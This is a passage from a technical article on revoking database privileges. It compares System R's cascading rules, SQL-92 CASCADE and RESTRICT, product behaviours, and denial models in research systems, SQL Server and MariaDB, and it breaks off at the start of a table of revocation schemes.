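Both rules keep privileges that come from an independent source. Griffiths and Wade thought this could be a problem even when the system followed their definition exactly. In their example, A grants a privilege to X at time 5, B grants the same privilege to X at time 10, and X grants it to Y at time 15. If A revokes its grant, Y keeps the privilege because X had already received it from B.

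But A may have given X the privilege so that X could pass it to Y. X might be a manager between A and Y, or X and Y might be programs in a pipeline, with Y using what X produces. A would then expect Y to lose access after the revocation. Whether Y does depends on when B made a grant that A may not know about. If B had made it at time 20, Y would have lost the privilege.

Griffiths and Wade called this "unattractive but acceptable" if A does not care whether Y keeps the privilege, but their timestamp scheme gives A no way to make sure Y loses it.

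Manuals for current databases still warn about independent grantors. Embarcadero's *Grant Authority Implications* gives an example in which two users, Galena and Sudhanshu, have each let a third, Spinoza, insert rows into a table and grant that privilege to others. Galena revokes her grant and believes Spinoza can no longer insert rows, but Spinoza still has the privilege from Sudhanshu. Embarcadero advises against handing out the grant option indiscriminately. One way to remove such a privilege completely is for every grantor to revoke it. Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains* gives the same instruction, except that a superuser and an object's owner can revoke privileges granted by each other.

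Having every grantor revoke the privilege works only if somebody can find them all and persuade them to act. In the example from Griffiths and Wade, it also removes more than A wanted. A did not object to X keeping the privilege B had granted, and wanted to withdraw only what X had passed on to Y on A's behalf.

### Labeled grants and capability trees

Griffiths and Wade's remedy was to let users label a grant, an idea they took from capability-based systems. A capability is a protected token that identifies an object and allows its holder to use that object in certain ways. The holder shares access by giving someone else a copy of the token.

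In the scheme from David Redell's 1974 thesis at the University of California, each copy is made from one particular capability. If A and B have each given X a capability for the same file, X must choose which of the two to copy for Y. Every copy therefore has exactly one parent, and the copies form a tree. When A revokes the capability it gave to X, the system removes that capability and everything below it in the tree, including any copy X made from it for Y, even if X still holds the capability from B.

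An ordinary System R grant does not identify its source in this way. X grants Y the privilege, and any earlier grant to X can support it. A label ties the grant to a particular source. In the labeled version of the example, the commands are:

1. At time 5, A grants all rights on EMPLOYEE to X, with the grant option and the label L1.
2. At time 10, B grants all rights on EMPLOYEE to X, with the grant option and no label.
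3. At time 15, X grants all rights on EMPLOYEE to Y, with the label L1.

If A now revokes the L1 grant, the system also deletes X's L1 grant to Y, even though X still holds all the rights from B's unlabeled grant. Labels do not affect ordinary access checks, so until the revocation Y can use the table as if the grant had no label.

The eight-grant example shows the drawback of labels. Suppose B and C each use their own label when they grant the privilege to D, and D and E put the matching label on every grant they make. E's access, and through it G's, must then carry B's label, because D had no other source at time 50. D can choose either B's label or C's for its grant to F. The table lists who loses access under each rule, and D keeps it in every case.

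| Rule | B revokes from D | C revokes from D |
|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered support | E and G | Nobody |
| Path from the owner | Nobody | Nobody |
| Labels, with B's label on the grant to F | E, F and G | Nobody |
| Labels, with C's label on the grant to F | E and G | F |

With a label, F's access depends on one grantor instead of either of two. B and C can predict more easily what their revocations will do, but F loses the protection of a second source. D could restore that protection by granting F the privilege twice, once under each label.

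Griffiths and Wade's labels are looser than Redell's trees because several grantors can use the same label. If B had also used L1 in the first example, X would have had the same labeled grant from an independent source, and Y would have kept the privilege after A's revocation. A can therefore revoke Y's privilege only if B uses a different label or none.

It also depends on X, because Griffiths and Wade made labels optional and described no way for A to force X to use one. If X leaves the label off the grant to Y, B's earlier grant to X can support it as before. Even if X uses the label, X still holds the privilege from B after A revokes and can immediately grant it to Y again.

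## CASCADE and RESTRICT in SQL and in commercial databases

System R applied one revocation rule to every ordinary grant, while the SQL standard lets the person issuing the command choose between two. With the keyword CASCADE, the database also removes the grants, views and other objects that depend on the revoked privilege. With RESTRICT, it refuses the command if any such dependents exist. The option GRANT OPTION FOR withdraws only the right to pass the privilege on.

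The 1989 version of the standard had no REVOKE statement, according to the *Handbook of Information Security Management*, although IBM's DB2 database provided one. The 1992 version, SQL-92, has all three options. Its rules appear in two public drafts, the international *Database Language SQL* (ISO/IEC, 1992) and the proposed American version, *Database Language SQL* (ANSI, 1993). The current edition dates from 2023, and ISO lists its replacement as a committee draft.

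### One script under each option

Suppose A owns the EMPLOYEE table and three commands follow. SELECT is SQL's name for the read privilege.

1. A issues GRANT SELECT ON EMPLOYEE TO B WITH GRANT OPTION.
2. B issues GRANT SELECT ON EMPLOYEE TO C.
3. A revokes from B, using one of the four forms in the table.

| A's command | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| REVOKE SELECT … CASCADE | Cannot read | Cannot read |
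| REVOKE SELECT … RESTRICT | Can read and grant, because the command fails | Can read |
| REVOKE GRANT OPTION FOR SELECT … CASCADE | Can read but not grant | Cannot read |
| REVOKE GRANT OPTION FOR SELECT … RESTRICT | Can read and grant, because the command fails | Can read |

If B had granted nothing and built nothing on the table, CASCADE and RESTRICT would have had the same effect.

The third command suits a case where A still trusts B with the data but not with choosing who else may see it. B keeps access, but C loses it. techshelps' *REVOKE Statement*, a copy of the SQL Server 6.5 manual, gives an example with the same outcome. When a table's owner revokes the grant option of a user called Matthew, Matthew can still read the table, but a third user, Jake, cannot.

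A can also use GRANT OPTION FOR to cut off C while leaving B's own access alone. A cannot revoke C's privilege directly, because a REVOKE command in SQL-92 matches only grants made by the person issuing it. If A tries REVOKE SELECT ON EMPLOYEE FROM C, the database finds no match and completes the command with the warning "privilege not revoked", and C can still read the table. A maintenance program that checks for errors but ignores warnings would treat the revocation as done. To remove C's access, A can instead revoke the grant option from B with CASCADE, as described in PostgreSQL's manual page for REVOKE, of which begriffs open source's *sql-revoke.txt* is a copy.

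None of the four commands bars B from future access, unlike SQL Server's separate DENY command. B may also have access to the table in other ways. According to SQL-99's *SQL Authorizationid*, a user in SQL:1999 has the privileges granted to them directly, to every role they hold, and to PUBLIC, which means everyone.

### How the standard decides that a privilege is abandoned

With either CASCADE or RESTRICT, the database must first identify the grants that would lose their basis, which SQL-92 calls abandoned. CASCADE deletes these grants, while RESTRICT makes the revocation fail if there are any.

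The database records each grant in what the standard calls a privilege descriptor. It names the grantor, the grantee, the kind of action and the object, and it indicates whether the grantee may pass the privilege on. Leaving aside views for the moment, ISO/IEC defines abandonment in four steps:

1. Find the grants that match the REVOKE command. The standard calls these the identified grants.
2. Draw a graph in which each point is a *grant*, not a user. An arrow runs from grant P to grant D if P entitled D's grantor to make D. For this, P must carry the grant option, cover the same action on the same object, and have gone to D's grantor or to PUBLIC.
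3. Mark as independent every grant with no incoming arrow. For a table, this is the owner's own privilege, which the database records as a grant from a special grantor called "_SYSTEM".
4. A grant is abandoned if it is not independent and every path to it from an independent grant passes through an identified one.

In the script, the only path to B's grant to C runs from A's ownership through A's grant to B. A's command identifies the grant to B, so the grant to C is abandoned.

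Unlike System R's procedure, these steps use no timestamps. The descriptor has no field for the time of a grant, and the definition of dependence does not require the supporting grant to come first. The rules for GRANT also require the database to delete redundant duplicates. If B grants C the same privilege twice, only one record remains, so the problem that Fagin found with repeated grants cannot arise. ISO/IEC (1999) likewise defines direct dependence without reference to time and requires duplicates to be removed.

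SQL-92 therefore uses the path rule taught at Harvey Mudd College and Simon Fraser University, not System R's time-ordered support. A database may use any internal method that has the same effect as the written rules. One that used timestamps to remove more grants than those rules do would not conform.

When A revokes the privilege from X, the rule also removes the grants that X and Y have made to each other. Although these grants support each other, they are removed because every path to them from A, the owner, passes through the revoked grant.

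If A has granted the privilege to PUBLIC with the grant option, that grant supports every other user's grants of the same privilege. Revoking the privilege from B would then leave nobody else's grant abandoned, so RESTRICT would not block the revocation.

The eight-grant example shows how the standard and System R differ. A granted the privilege to B and C, who both granted it to D. D granted it to E and F, and E granted it to G.

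| Revocation | RESTRICT | Grants that CASCADE deletes | Users who lose access in SQL-92 | Users who lose access in System R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B revokes from D | Succeeds | 4 | Nobody | E and G |
| C revokes from D | Succeeds | 6 | Nobody | Nobody |
| A revokes from B | Fails | 2 and 4 | B | B, E and G |
| A revokes from C | Fails | 3 and 6 | C | C |

When B revokes the privilege from D with RESTRICT, the revocation succeeds because C's grant to D still supports every grant D has made. When A revokes the privilege from B with RESTRICT, the revocation fails because of grant 4, B's grant to D. Only B, whom A meant to remove, would have lost access, since D would have kept the privilege through C.

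A REVOKE command with RESTRICT fails if another grant would be abandoned, even if that grant's recipient would keep access. In the script, the command would fail even if A had also granted SELECT directly to C. C would keep access, but B's grant to C would still be abandoned.

### Views, constraints and other dependent objects

Revoking a privilege can remove views as well as grants. In System R, Griffiths and Wade handled this with two procedures, REVOKE and DROP, that call each other. They first described these for a simplified system in which a user has either every privilege on a table or none, and has been granted any given table only once. REVOKE deletes a grant, calls itself for each grant the recipient made, and calls DROP for each view the recipient built on the table. DROP deletes the view's definition, calls REVOKE for each grant of the view, and calls itself for each view built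 on top of it. A system table called SYSUSAGE records which views use which tables, and who defined the views.

The full system adds timestamps, and a view survives only if its definer still holds a grant on the underlying table that is older than the view. Suppose A grants B SELECT on a table at time 10, B defines a view on it at time 12, and C, with independent authority, grants B the same privilege at time 15. If A then revokes its grant, System R drops the view, even though B could immediately define it again. SQL-92 keeps the view because B still has the SELECT privilege.

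In another case SQL-92 is stricter than System R, because it requires the view's definer to hold SELECT in particular. If B loses SELECT on EMPLOYEE but can still insert rows, SQL-92 treats the view as abandoned, while System R would keep it.

SQL-92 includes views in the same graph as grants. Suppose B defines a view of the toy department's staff and lets D read it. B's privilege on the view comes from "_SYSTEM", like an owner's privilege on a table, but it isn't independent, because it depends on B's SELECT privilege on EMPLOYEE. The path to D's grant therefore starts at A's ownership and passes through A's grant to B, then B's privilege on the view. If A revokes B's SELECT privilege with CASCADE, the database removes D's grant and runs DROP VIEW with CASCADE on B's view, which also drops any views built on it.

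The standard extends the idea to rules about data. A user needs the REFERENCES privilege to make a table refer to someone else's. Suppose A has granted it to B, and B has created a table of project assignments with a constraint that every assignment must name someone listed in EMPLOYEE. If A revokes REFERENCES with CASCADE, the database drops the constraint but keeps B's table and its rows, and nobody sees an error. B's table will then accept assignments for employees who do not exist, and the bad data may not be noticed until much later. The loss of a view is easier to notice because the next query on it fails.

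With RESTRICT, the command fails if it would leave an abandoned grant, view, constraint or assertion (a condition that can cover several tables). Even a view that only B uses is enough to stop A's command.

If A uses GRANT OPTION FOR to revoke only B's grant option on EMPLOYEE, B can still read the table, so the view stays and B can still use it. But B can grant access to a view only while holding the grant option on the tables beneath it. The standard therefore treats B's privilege on the view as "modified", meaning that B keeps it but can no longer grant it. CASCADE removes D's access to the view because it depended on B's right to grant that access.

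The 1992 draft from ISO/IEC seems to contain a mistake here. In an ordinary revocation, a grant is abandoned if every path to it includes an identified or modified grant. In a GRANT OPTION FOR revocation, only modified grants count. D's grant meets that condition, but C's grant on the table itself does not, because A's grant to B is identified but not modified. Taken literally, the rule would make CASCADE remove D's access through the view and leave C's direct access in place. This was probably unintended, because the same draft makes the RESTRICT form fail whenever a grant like C's exists, with the error "dependent privilege descriptors still exist". SQL Server 6.5 removed such grants, as Jake's case shows.

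### What individual products do

Database products broadly follow the standard but differ in what happens when the user omits both keywords. The SQL-92 syntax requires CASCADE or RESTRICT in every REVOKE command, so the standard has no default. PostgreSQL makes the keyword optional and does not remove dependent privileges unless the command includes CASCADE. SAP's MaxDB 7.6 has the opposite default for views. If a view's owner loses the SELECT privilege the view relies on, MaxDB drops the view when the command includes CASCADE or neither keyword. An administrator who moves from PostgreSQL to MaxDB and still omits the keyword may therefore drop views by accident.

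| Product | B's grant to C when A revokes from B | Other dependents |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL 16 and later | CASCADE removes it; otherwise the command fails | Grants of role membership follow the same rule |
| Ingres 10S | CASCADE removes it; RESTRICT protects it | CASCADE destroys dependent views |
| SAP MaxDB 7.6 | The database removes whatever B passed on from the revoked privileges | Views go unless the command includes RESTRICT, together with the views, privileges and synonyms that depend on them |
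| Mimer SQL | The database removes it when B loses the last grant that carried the grant option | The database drops routines and triggers whose creator has lost the access they need |

Actian's *Restrict versus Cascade*, in the Ingres manual, gives an example much like the chain in the script. Jerry grants SELECT on an employees table to Tom, Tom grants it to Sylvester, and Sylvester defines a view of the employees in New Jersey. When Jerry revokes the privilege from Tom with CASCADE, Sylvester and anyone Sylvester granted it to also lose it, and Ingres destroys the view.

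MaxDB can also remove part of a view. If the view's owner loses SELECT on a column that the view only displays, MaxDB drops that column from the view and repeats the process for views built on it. If the view's query uses the column to filter rows, MaxDB drops the whole view. For example, a view of names and salaries in the toy department would become a list of names if its owner lost SELECT on the salary column, but would be dropped entirely if the owner lost SELECT on the department column.

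Mimer SQL covers more kinds of object than the 1992 standard did, including routines (stored programs) and triggers (programs that run automatically when a table changes). According to Mimer's *REVOKE ACCESS PRIVILEGE*, the effect on both grants and programs depends on whether a user loses the "last instance" of a privilege. When a user loses the last instance that carried the grant option, Mimer recursively revokes the grants that user made under it.

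As worded, Mimer's rule is the counting test that Griffiths and Wade rejected. It agrees with the standard only if Mimer prevents cycles of grants or checks for them in some other way.

A database can also conform to the core of the standard without offering CASCADE. Microsoft quotes the rules for an optional feature, F034 "Extended REVOKE statement", in its documentation of SQL Server's support for the standard. Without this feature, a conforming command may not use CASCADE or GRANT OPTION FOR, and users may revoke privileges only on objects in schemas (named collections of tables and other objects) that they own. Someone writing SQL to run on any core-conforming database can rely only on an owner's REVOKE with RESTRICT.

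### Roles and the identity of the grantor

The 1999 ISO/IEC standard extended REVOKE to roles. A user who receives a role with the ADMIN OPTION may grant it to others, much as a user with the grant option may grant a privilege. The command for revoking a role offers the same choice between CASCADE and RESTRICT, and its ADMIN OPTION FOR clause withdraws only the right to grant the role. The standard forbids cycles in which two roles contain each other, but this does not stop users from granting an ordinary privilege to each other.

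PostgreSQL took much longer to apply the choice to roles. Before version 16, released in 2023, it did not track which grants of role membership depended on others, and CASCADE had no effect on them. If A made B a member of a role with the ADMIN OPTION, and B then added C, removing B left C in the role. Since version 16, PostgreSQL has treated C's membership as dependent on B's, so A's command to remove B fails unless it includes CASCADE, which also removes C. A script that worked before an upgrade can therefore fail with an error afterward.

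PostgreSQL 16 also split role membership into options that an administrator can revoke separately, as the syntax in begriffs open source shows. ADMIN OPTION FOR works as in the SQL standard. INHERIT OPTION FOR stops the member from using the role's privileges automatically, and SET OPTION FOR stops the member from switching to the role.

The 1999 standard also let users choose whom the database records as the grantor. A user working in a role can add GRANTED BY CURRENT_ROLE to a GRANT command, and the database then records the role as the grantor instead of the person. The grant depends on the role's privileges, so if B makes the grant and later leaves the role, it stays in place, and another user acting in the role can revoke it. However, the record no longer shows that B made the grant.

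### Weighing the two options

RESTRICT is the safer choice when A doesn't know what B has done with the privilege. The command either changes nothing or removes B's access without affecting anyone else's grants, views or constraints. If it fails, A can find out who depends on B before deciding whether to go ahead, whereas System R gave no such warning.

However, A may learn little from the failure. SQL-92 classes it as a "syntax error or access rule violation", and the standard fields for such an error can hold the name of a table and a column but not of a user or a grant. A product may give more detail in its error message, but the standard does not require this.

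The larger problem is that B can block the command. In its SESAM/SQL manual, Fujitsu advises users to check for dependent privileges before issuing a REVOKE with RESTRICT. If there are any, the users who granted them must revoke them first. If A granted a privilege to B, B to C, and C to E, then C must revoke it from E, then B from C, and finally A from B. A therefore can't end B's access unless B cooperates. An employee who is changing jobs will probably help, but someone who has abused the privilege can refuse. That person can also protect every future privilege against RESTRICT by defining a private view as soon as they receive it.

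Fujitsu notes that the database never rejects CASCADE for this reason, so CASCADE is the only option A can rely on if B is unwilling to cooperate. However, A may break working programs without first seeing which ones, and the damage is hard to undo. Granting the privilege to B again does not restore B's grant to C, the definition of a dropped view or a constraint on somebody's table, so someone has to remember what was there and create it again.

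A mistaken CASCADE can disrupt other people's work, while a mistaken RESTRICT only delays A, so in routine administration it makes sense to try RESTRICT first and use CASCADE only after investigating a failure. PostgreSQL uses RESTRICT by default, but a script that ignores the resulting error will leave B's access in place. In an emergency, CASCADE should come first and the investigation afterwards, because B can use the privilege or pass it to someone else while A traces the dependents.

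Neither keyword suits the case where B changes post and A wants to remove B's privilege but keep the grants B made. Under the standard's rule, A can get close to this result in two steps. A first grants the privilege directly to C, with the grant option if C has passed it on, and then revokes it from B with CASCADE. B's grant to C disappears, but C still has the privilege from A. C's grants to others also survive, because a path now leads to them through A's new grant. With RESTRICT, the second step would fail because B's old grant to C would still be abandoned.

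This method works only when grants have no timestamps. In System R, A's new grant to C would be later than the grants C had already made, so it could not support them, and the cascade would delete them. Even in SQL, A has to know everyone who received the privilege from B and, before the cascade drops B's views, has to replace any that other people use.

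## Revoking without cascading, and explicit denials

Bertino and colleagues proposed non-cascading revocation, a single operation that removes a user's privilege but keeps the grants that user made. Unlike the two-step method in SQL, it also works when grants have timestamps. They also proposed explicit denials, which address a different problem by blocking a person's access regardless of what other grantors do.

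They argued against always cascading with the example of a promoted employee. If B is promoted in the eight-grant example and A revokes B's privilege with a cascade, E and G also lose access. D then has to reissue grant 5 before E can reissue grant 8.

### Restating the target's grants

A cascading revocation produces the record that would exist if the revoker had never made the grant. A non-cascading one produces the record that would exist if the revoker had personally made the grants that the target went on to make with the privilege. It has three steps:

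1. Find the grants from the revoker to the target that match the command. This is the set REV, as before.
2. For every grant that a member of REV supports, add a copy with the revoker as grantor. The copy keeps the original recipient, timestamp and grant option. The system makes no copy if the recipient is the revoker or the target. Call the set of copies SUP.
3. Run the ordinary cascading revocation on the enlarged record, AS ∪ SUP.

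Suppose B revokes the privilege from D in this way. Grant 4 matches the command and supports grants 5 and 7, so the system adds a grant from B to E with time 50 and one from B to F with time 70. The cascade then deletes grant 4 and D's original grant to E, which has no other support. E's grant to G, made at time 80, survives because E now holds the privilege from B with time 50. D's original grant to F also survives because C's grant to D supports it, so F holds the privilege from both B and D.

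If C revokes from D instead, the system restates only the grant to F, because C's grant to D came too late to support D's grant to E.

| | B revokes from D | C revokes from D | A revokes from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated grants | 5 and 7, from B | 7, from C | 4, from A |
| Deleted grants | 4 and the original 5 | 6 | 2 and the original 4 |
| Who loses access | Nobody | Nobody | B |
| Who would lose access in a cascade | E and G | Nobody | B, E and G |

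The last column shows the promotion, which affects only B. In the first two columns D keeps access as well, because non-cascading revocation changes what happens to the grants the target made but doesn't affect grants other people made to the target.

The copied grants must keep their old timestamps. If the system stamped B's new grant to E with the time of the revocation, say 90, E's grant to G at time 80 would be older than the only grant supporting it, and the cascade would delete it. The backdated copies still have support themselves, because B must have held the privilege before granting it to D, and D made its grants after that.

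Revoking a privilege without a cascade can still take access away from other users when views are involved. In another example from Bertino and colleagues, A revokes B's read privilege on a table T1 without a cascade, after B has built several views on the table. One view uses data only from T1, and B has let a colleague read it. A becomes a second owner of that view and the grantor of the colleague's access, and the view lasts until both owners have asked the system to drop it. Another view combines T1 with a table T2. Because A has no privilege on T2, A cannot take over that view, and under their definition anyone B allowed to read it loses access.

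### Answering for someone else's grants

After B's non-cascading revocation, the record lists B as the person who gave E access, although B never did so and may not know who E is. Bertino and colleagues treat this as an accountability problem and suggest two remedies. The system can tell revokers which grants it will put in their names, or it can log who first issued each grant, because the revocation removes the original grantor from the permission tables.

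The log helps an auditor who later asks why E had access, but it doesn't stop B from adopting a bad grant. A list shown at the time of the revocation might, if B reads it. B can revoke a bad grant on the list because the operation makes B its recorded grantor. Before the operation, only D could withdraw E's access directly.

In exchange, D loses the power to withdraw E's access. D still holds the privilege from C, with the grant option, but B is now E's only grantor. D alone cannot end F's access either, since F also holds the privilege from B. This is welcome when B is removing a careless or dishonest D, but when B is only tidying up after a reorganization, D may be surprised to lose control over people D let in.

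### How a denial blocks a grant

A negative authorization, or denial, stops C from giving D the privilege again a minute later, which neither kind of revocation does. It lists the same items as a grant, with a minus sign, and never carries the grant option. Anyone who holds a privilege with the grant option can deny it to others. The target of a denial can't use, grant or revoke the privilege. The model has no way to deny the grant option alone.

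D may already hold grants when B issues the denial. Deleting them would let B undo C's decision, but in this model users may revoke only what they granted themselves. Rejecting the denial would stop B from using authority that B has. Bertino and colleagues therefore keep both the grants and the denial. The denial blocks D's existing grants, which stay in the permission tables but have no effect, and any that D receives later. Later researchers called this lasting effect resilience.

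Each blocked grant has a blocking time:

blocking time = the later of (a) the time of the grant and (b) the time of the earliest denial that blocks it

Suppose B revokes D's privilege with a cascade, leaving grants 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and then issues a denial against D at time 90. The denial blocks grant 6, from C to D, and sets its blocking time to 90. A blocked grant can support only grants made before its blocking time, so D's grant to F at time 70 stays valid, but D can't make new grants from time 90 on. If C grants D the privilege again at time 100, the new grant has a blocking time of 100 and never takes effect.

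When B revokes the denial, D can use grant 6 again at once. A denial is therefore suitable for suspending someone temporarily, for example during an investigation or a long absence. Revoking the privilege and granting it again later would delete the grants and views that depended on it. A denial issued by mistake is equally easy to undo.

Denials also simplify exceptions. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati give the example of a group of a thousand users in which everyone except Bob should have access. An administrator can grant access to the group and deny it to Bob, instead of issuing 999 separate grants or setting up another group.

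A denial, like a grant, depends on its issuer's authority. If A revokes B's privilege with a cascade, B's denial of D disappears along with B's grants, and D can read the table again through C, even though A may have meant to tighten access. A non-cascading revocation avoids this because it is defined to reissue B's denials as well as B's grants with A as the issuer, so D stays out.

### What a denial leaves in force

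The denial issued to D does not affect F. In designing the model, Bertino and colleagues chose not to block grants the target had already made, because the issuer might not want this. If B also wants to block F and others, B has to issue a denial to each of them.

This suits a suspension, where F's work should continue while D is away. It is a weak response to abuse, because D may have given the privilege to an accomplice. In that case, B needs a cascading revocation for the people who depend on B's authority and a denial for D. B also has to find the people who, like F, would keep access through C, and then deny them too.

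F's grant also becomes harder to remove, because D made it and can no longer revoke anything. The grant disappears if C revokes the privilege from D with a cascade, or if A does the same to C. If C revokes without a cascade, the system reissues F's grant in C's name. This is why no denial can block the owner's own privilege. Every chain of grants begins with the owner, so the owner can still revoke it however many people further down are blocked.

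Bertino and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that any holder of the grant option could use denials to shut out every user except the table's creator. Suppose D, who holds the privilege from both B and C, pre-emptively issues denials against them. B and C can then no longer revoke their grants to D. A can issue a denial against D, but D's earlier denials and grants stay in force. To undo D's denials, A has to revoke the privilege from both B and C with a cascade, which removes D's authority and denials, and then grant the privilege to B and C again. Bertino and colleagues suggested a separate privilege for issuing denials but left it out of the model.

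### When a grant and a denial conflict

In the model of Bertino and colleagues, a denial overrides every grant except the owner's. This rule also applies to grants and denials that users inherit from groups. They chose this rule as the "safest solution". The Andrew File System, a networked file system, followed the same rule, but only a file's owner could issue grants or denials.

Other designers gave priority to the more specific rule. In SeaView, a secure database project at the research institute SRI, a rule about a user overrode a rule about the user's group, and a denial overrode a grant only when both were at the same level. A SeaView denial also covered every kind of access, so nobody could let a user read a table while forbidding that user to insert rows. ORION, an object-oriented database, attached its rules only to groups. A user had access if any of their groups had a grant that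 no more specific rule overrode, even if another of their groups had a denial.

The more specific rule is usually what the administrator intended, as with the denial to Bob. But Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati show that "more specific" does not always have a clear meaning. Suppose everyone in a university may read a file, except members of the computer science department. George belongs to both computer science and engineering. The department is more specific than the university, which suggests refusing him, but he is also a member of the university through engineering, where nothing overrides the general grant. If the system uses a variant of the specificity rule and follows each line of membership separately, both the grant and the denial apply to George, so it needs another rule to decide.

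Two rules can also be specific in different ways. If the computer science faculty may read a mail folder, but the whole department may not read the personal folder inside it, the first rule covers a narrower group and the second a narrower folder, so neither is more specific overall. Sometimes the general rule should win. An organization may want to keep all consultants away from private projects, without exception, but if the more specific rule prevails, any grant to an individual consultant overrides the ban.

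Letting denials override grants settles all of these cases, but it allows exceptions only to grants, not to denials. A consultant who needs access to a private project cannot get it without leaving the consultants' group. ORION addressed this with two strengths of rule. More specific rules overrode weak ones, while strong rules overrode every weak rule and could not contradict each other. *Supporting Multiple Access Control Policies in Database Systems* (Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati, 1996) likewise distinguishes authorizations that users must strictly obey from those that permit exceptions. Systems can also give priority to whichever rule comes first in a list, to the more senior grantor or to the more recent rule.

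### DENY in SQL Server and MariaDB

SQL Server's DENY command differs from the 1997 model. According to Microsoft's *DENY (Transact-SQL)*, a denial takes precedence over all permissions, but it does not apply to an object's owner or to members of sysadmin, the server's top administrative role. A user needs CONTROL permission on the object to issue a denial. This permission is much broader than the grant option, so D could not use DENY to disable B and C merely by holding a privilege that they had passed on.

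DENY has almost the opposite effect on the target's earlier grants from the one Bertino and colleagues chose. If the target received the permission with the grant option, the command fails unless it includes CASCADE, which extends the denial to everyone the target granted the permission to. This works well when the target has granted the permission to an accomplice, but badly when the administrator only wants to suspend the target temporarily. In the eight-grant example, an administrator could not deny D without also denying E and F, even though F has independent support through C.

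Lifting the denial is awkward for the same reason. Microsoft's *REVOKE (Transact-SQL)* describes REVOKE as the way to remove both denials and grants. But revoking a permission from someone who received it with the grant option requires CASCADE, which removes both the grant and the denial. An administrator who ends a suspension this way should expect to grant the permission again.

According to Microsoft's *GRANT (Transact-SQL)*, a later grant of a permission also removes a DENY of it on the same object. So a colleague who hasn't heard about the denial could undo it by accident, which is the mistake negative authorizations were meant to prevent. A denial on a larger object that contains the first, such as a table's schema, still overrides the new grant. An administrator who wants a lasting block is therefore safer placing it at that level, provided the person needs nothing else in the schema.

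SQL Server makes an exception for columns. A denial on a whole table does not override a grant on one of its columns, so a user with a DENY on EMPLOYEE could still read the salary column if someone had granted access to that column. Microsoft's *DENY Object Permissions (Transact-SQL)* attributes this to compatibility with older versions, and notes that the behavior differs in Common Criteria compliance mode, a stricter security setting.

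MariaDB, an open-source database, added its own DENY in version 13.1. During development, a reviewer on the maria-developers mailing list distinguished two designs. A denial could block only one set of grants, in which case a user might regain access by switching to a role with its own grant, or it could override all the user's grants together. MariaDB's *DENY* describes the second design, in which a denial attached to any role a user holds overrides a grant from any other role.

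| | Bertino and colleagues | SQL Server | MariaDB 13.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can issue a denial | Anyone with the grant option | Anyone with CONTROL permission | Anyone with the grant option and the privilege |
| Who is exempt | The table's owner | The object's owner and sysadmin members | Nobody |
| Later grant to the same user on the same table | Denial stays | Denial disappears | Denial stays |
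| Denial on a table, grant on one column | Not covered | Grant wins | Denial wins |

MariaDB lets the more specific rule take precedence in one case, when administrators use patterns to name databases. A user who is denied access to all databases whose names begin with "h" but granted access to the one called "hr" can read "hr". MariaDB also differs from the 1997 model in how it handles views. In the 1997 model, other people keep their access to a view after a denial against its owner, whereas a MariaDB view that runs with its definer's privileges stops working for everyone if a denial removes a privilege the definer needs.

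Users may find such failures hard to explain, because MariaDB shows denials only to people who can read the database that holds its permission tables. Others see their grants but not the denials that override them.

Because no account is exempt, a denial can also lock out the administrators. A denial to PUBLIC covers every account, including root, the main administrative account, so it would normally take away the authority needed to lift it. MariaDB therefore lets anyone who can update the table of permissions revoke a denial to PUBLIC. But if an administrator denies PUBLIC the UPDATE privilege on everything, this no longer works. Someone then has to delete the PUBLIC entry from the permissions table directly, which also removes every other denial to PUBLIC.

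## The three-way classification of revocation schemes

System R's cascade, the non-cascading operation and explicit denials each determine a different part of a revocation's effect. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) treats those parts as three separate choices, called propagation, dominance and resilience. Each has two options, which makes eight schemes.

Hagström and colleagues drew the classification from schemes that database systems had already implemented, and defined it only semi-formally. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum later wrote the schemes out step by step and in formal logic, in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (2019). The steps below come from that report.

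### Propagation, dominance and resilience

Propagation is whether a revocation affects only the target (local) or also those who depended on the target's grants (global). Suppose A has granted a privilege to B, and B has granted it to C. If A then revokes it from B, C keeps it under a local revocation but loses it under a global one.

Dominance concerns the grants that other people have made to the target. A weak revocation leaves these grants in place, while a strong one also removes those whose grantors depend on the revoker for their authority. Suppose A, the owner, has granted a privilege to B and C, and C has also granted it to B. If A revokes B's privilege weakly, B keeps it through C. A strong revocation also removes C's grant to B, because C's authority comes from A, so B loses the privilege.

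Resilience concerns whether the revocation lasts. A non-resilient revocation, or delete, removes grants from the record. A resilient one, or negative, adds a denial that makes the affected grants inactive but leaves them in the record. Suppose A revokes B's privilege and C then grants it to B again. B can use the new grant if A's revocation was a delete, but not if it was a negative and the system lets denials override grants.

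### Separate rights to grant and to deny

The 2001 framework includes a separate privilege for issuing denials, which Bertino and colleagues had suggested but not developed. It represents a permission as a sign, plus for a grant or minus for a denial, and two values, each T (true) or F (false). The first value shows whether the holder may grant the privilege to others, and the second shows whether the holder may issue denials.

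| Permission held | Grants the holder may make | May the holder issue denials? |
|---|---|---|
| (+, T, T) | All four kinds in this column of permissions | Yes |
| (+, T, F) | (+, T, F) and (+, F, F) | No |
| (+, F, T) | None | Yes |
| (+, F, F) | None | No |

The 2001 paper also lets holders of (+, F, T) grant plain access. Cramer and colleagues consider this a mistake because it contradicts the paper's own explanations.

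A user holds a permission if a chain of grants leads from the root to that user, with each grant entitling its recipient to make the next. Every grant and denial in the record must come from someone who holds a permission that allows it. Hagström and colleagues call this the connectivity property. It resembles Bertino and colleagues' rule that every grant must have a chain of supporting grants, except that the order of the grants does not matter. The framework therefore uses the path rule, as SQL-92 does.

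With four kinds of permission, a revocation can weaken a grant instead of removing it. Suppose D holds (+, T, T) from B and (+, T, F) from C, and has given E (+, T, T). B then revokes its grant to D with a weak global delete. D can no longer give anyone the right to issue denials, so the system replaces D's grant to E with (+, T, F), the strongest grant D can still make. If E has no grants from anyone else, it can still use the privilege and pass it on, but can no longer deny it to anyone.

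### The eight schemes on one graph

Two changes to the eight-grant example show how the schemes differ. C receives the privilege from B instead of A, and C's grant to D does not carry the grant option. The other six grants stay the same, and all carry the right to grant and the right to deny: grant 1, from the system to A, which represents A's ownership, and the grants from A to B, B to D, D to E, D to F, and E to G.

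B then revokes the privilege from D. A, B and C keep it under every scheme. The table shows what happens to the others in a system where grants override denials.

| Scheme | Effect on the graph | Who keeps access among D, E, F and G | A situation that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
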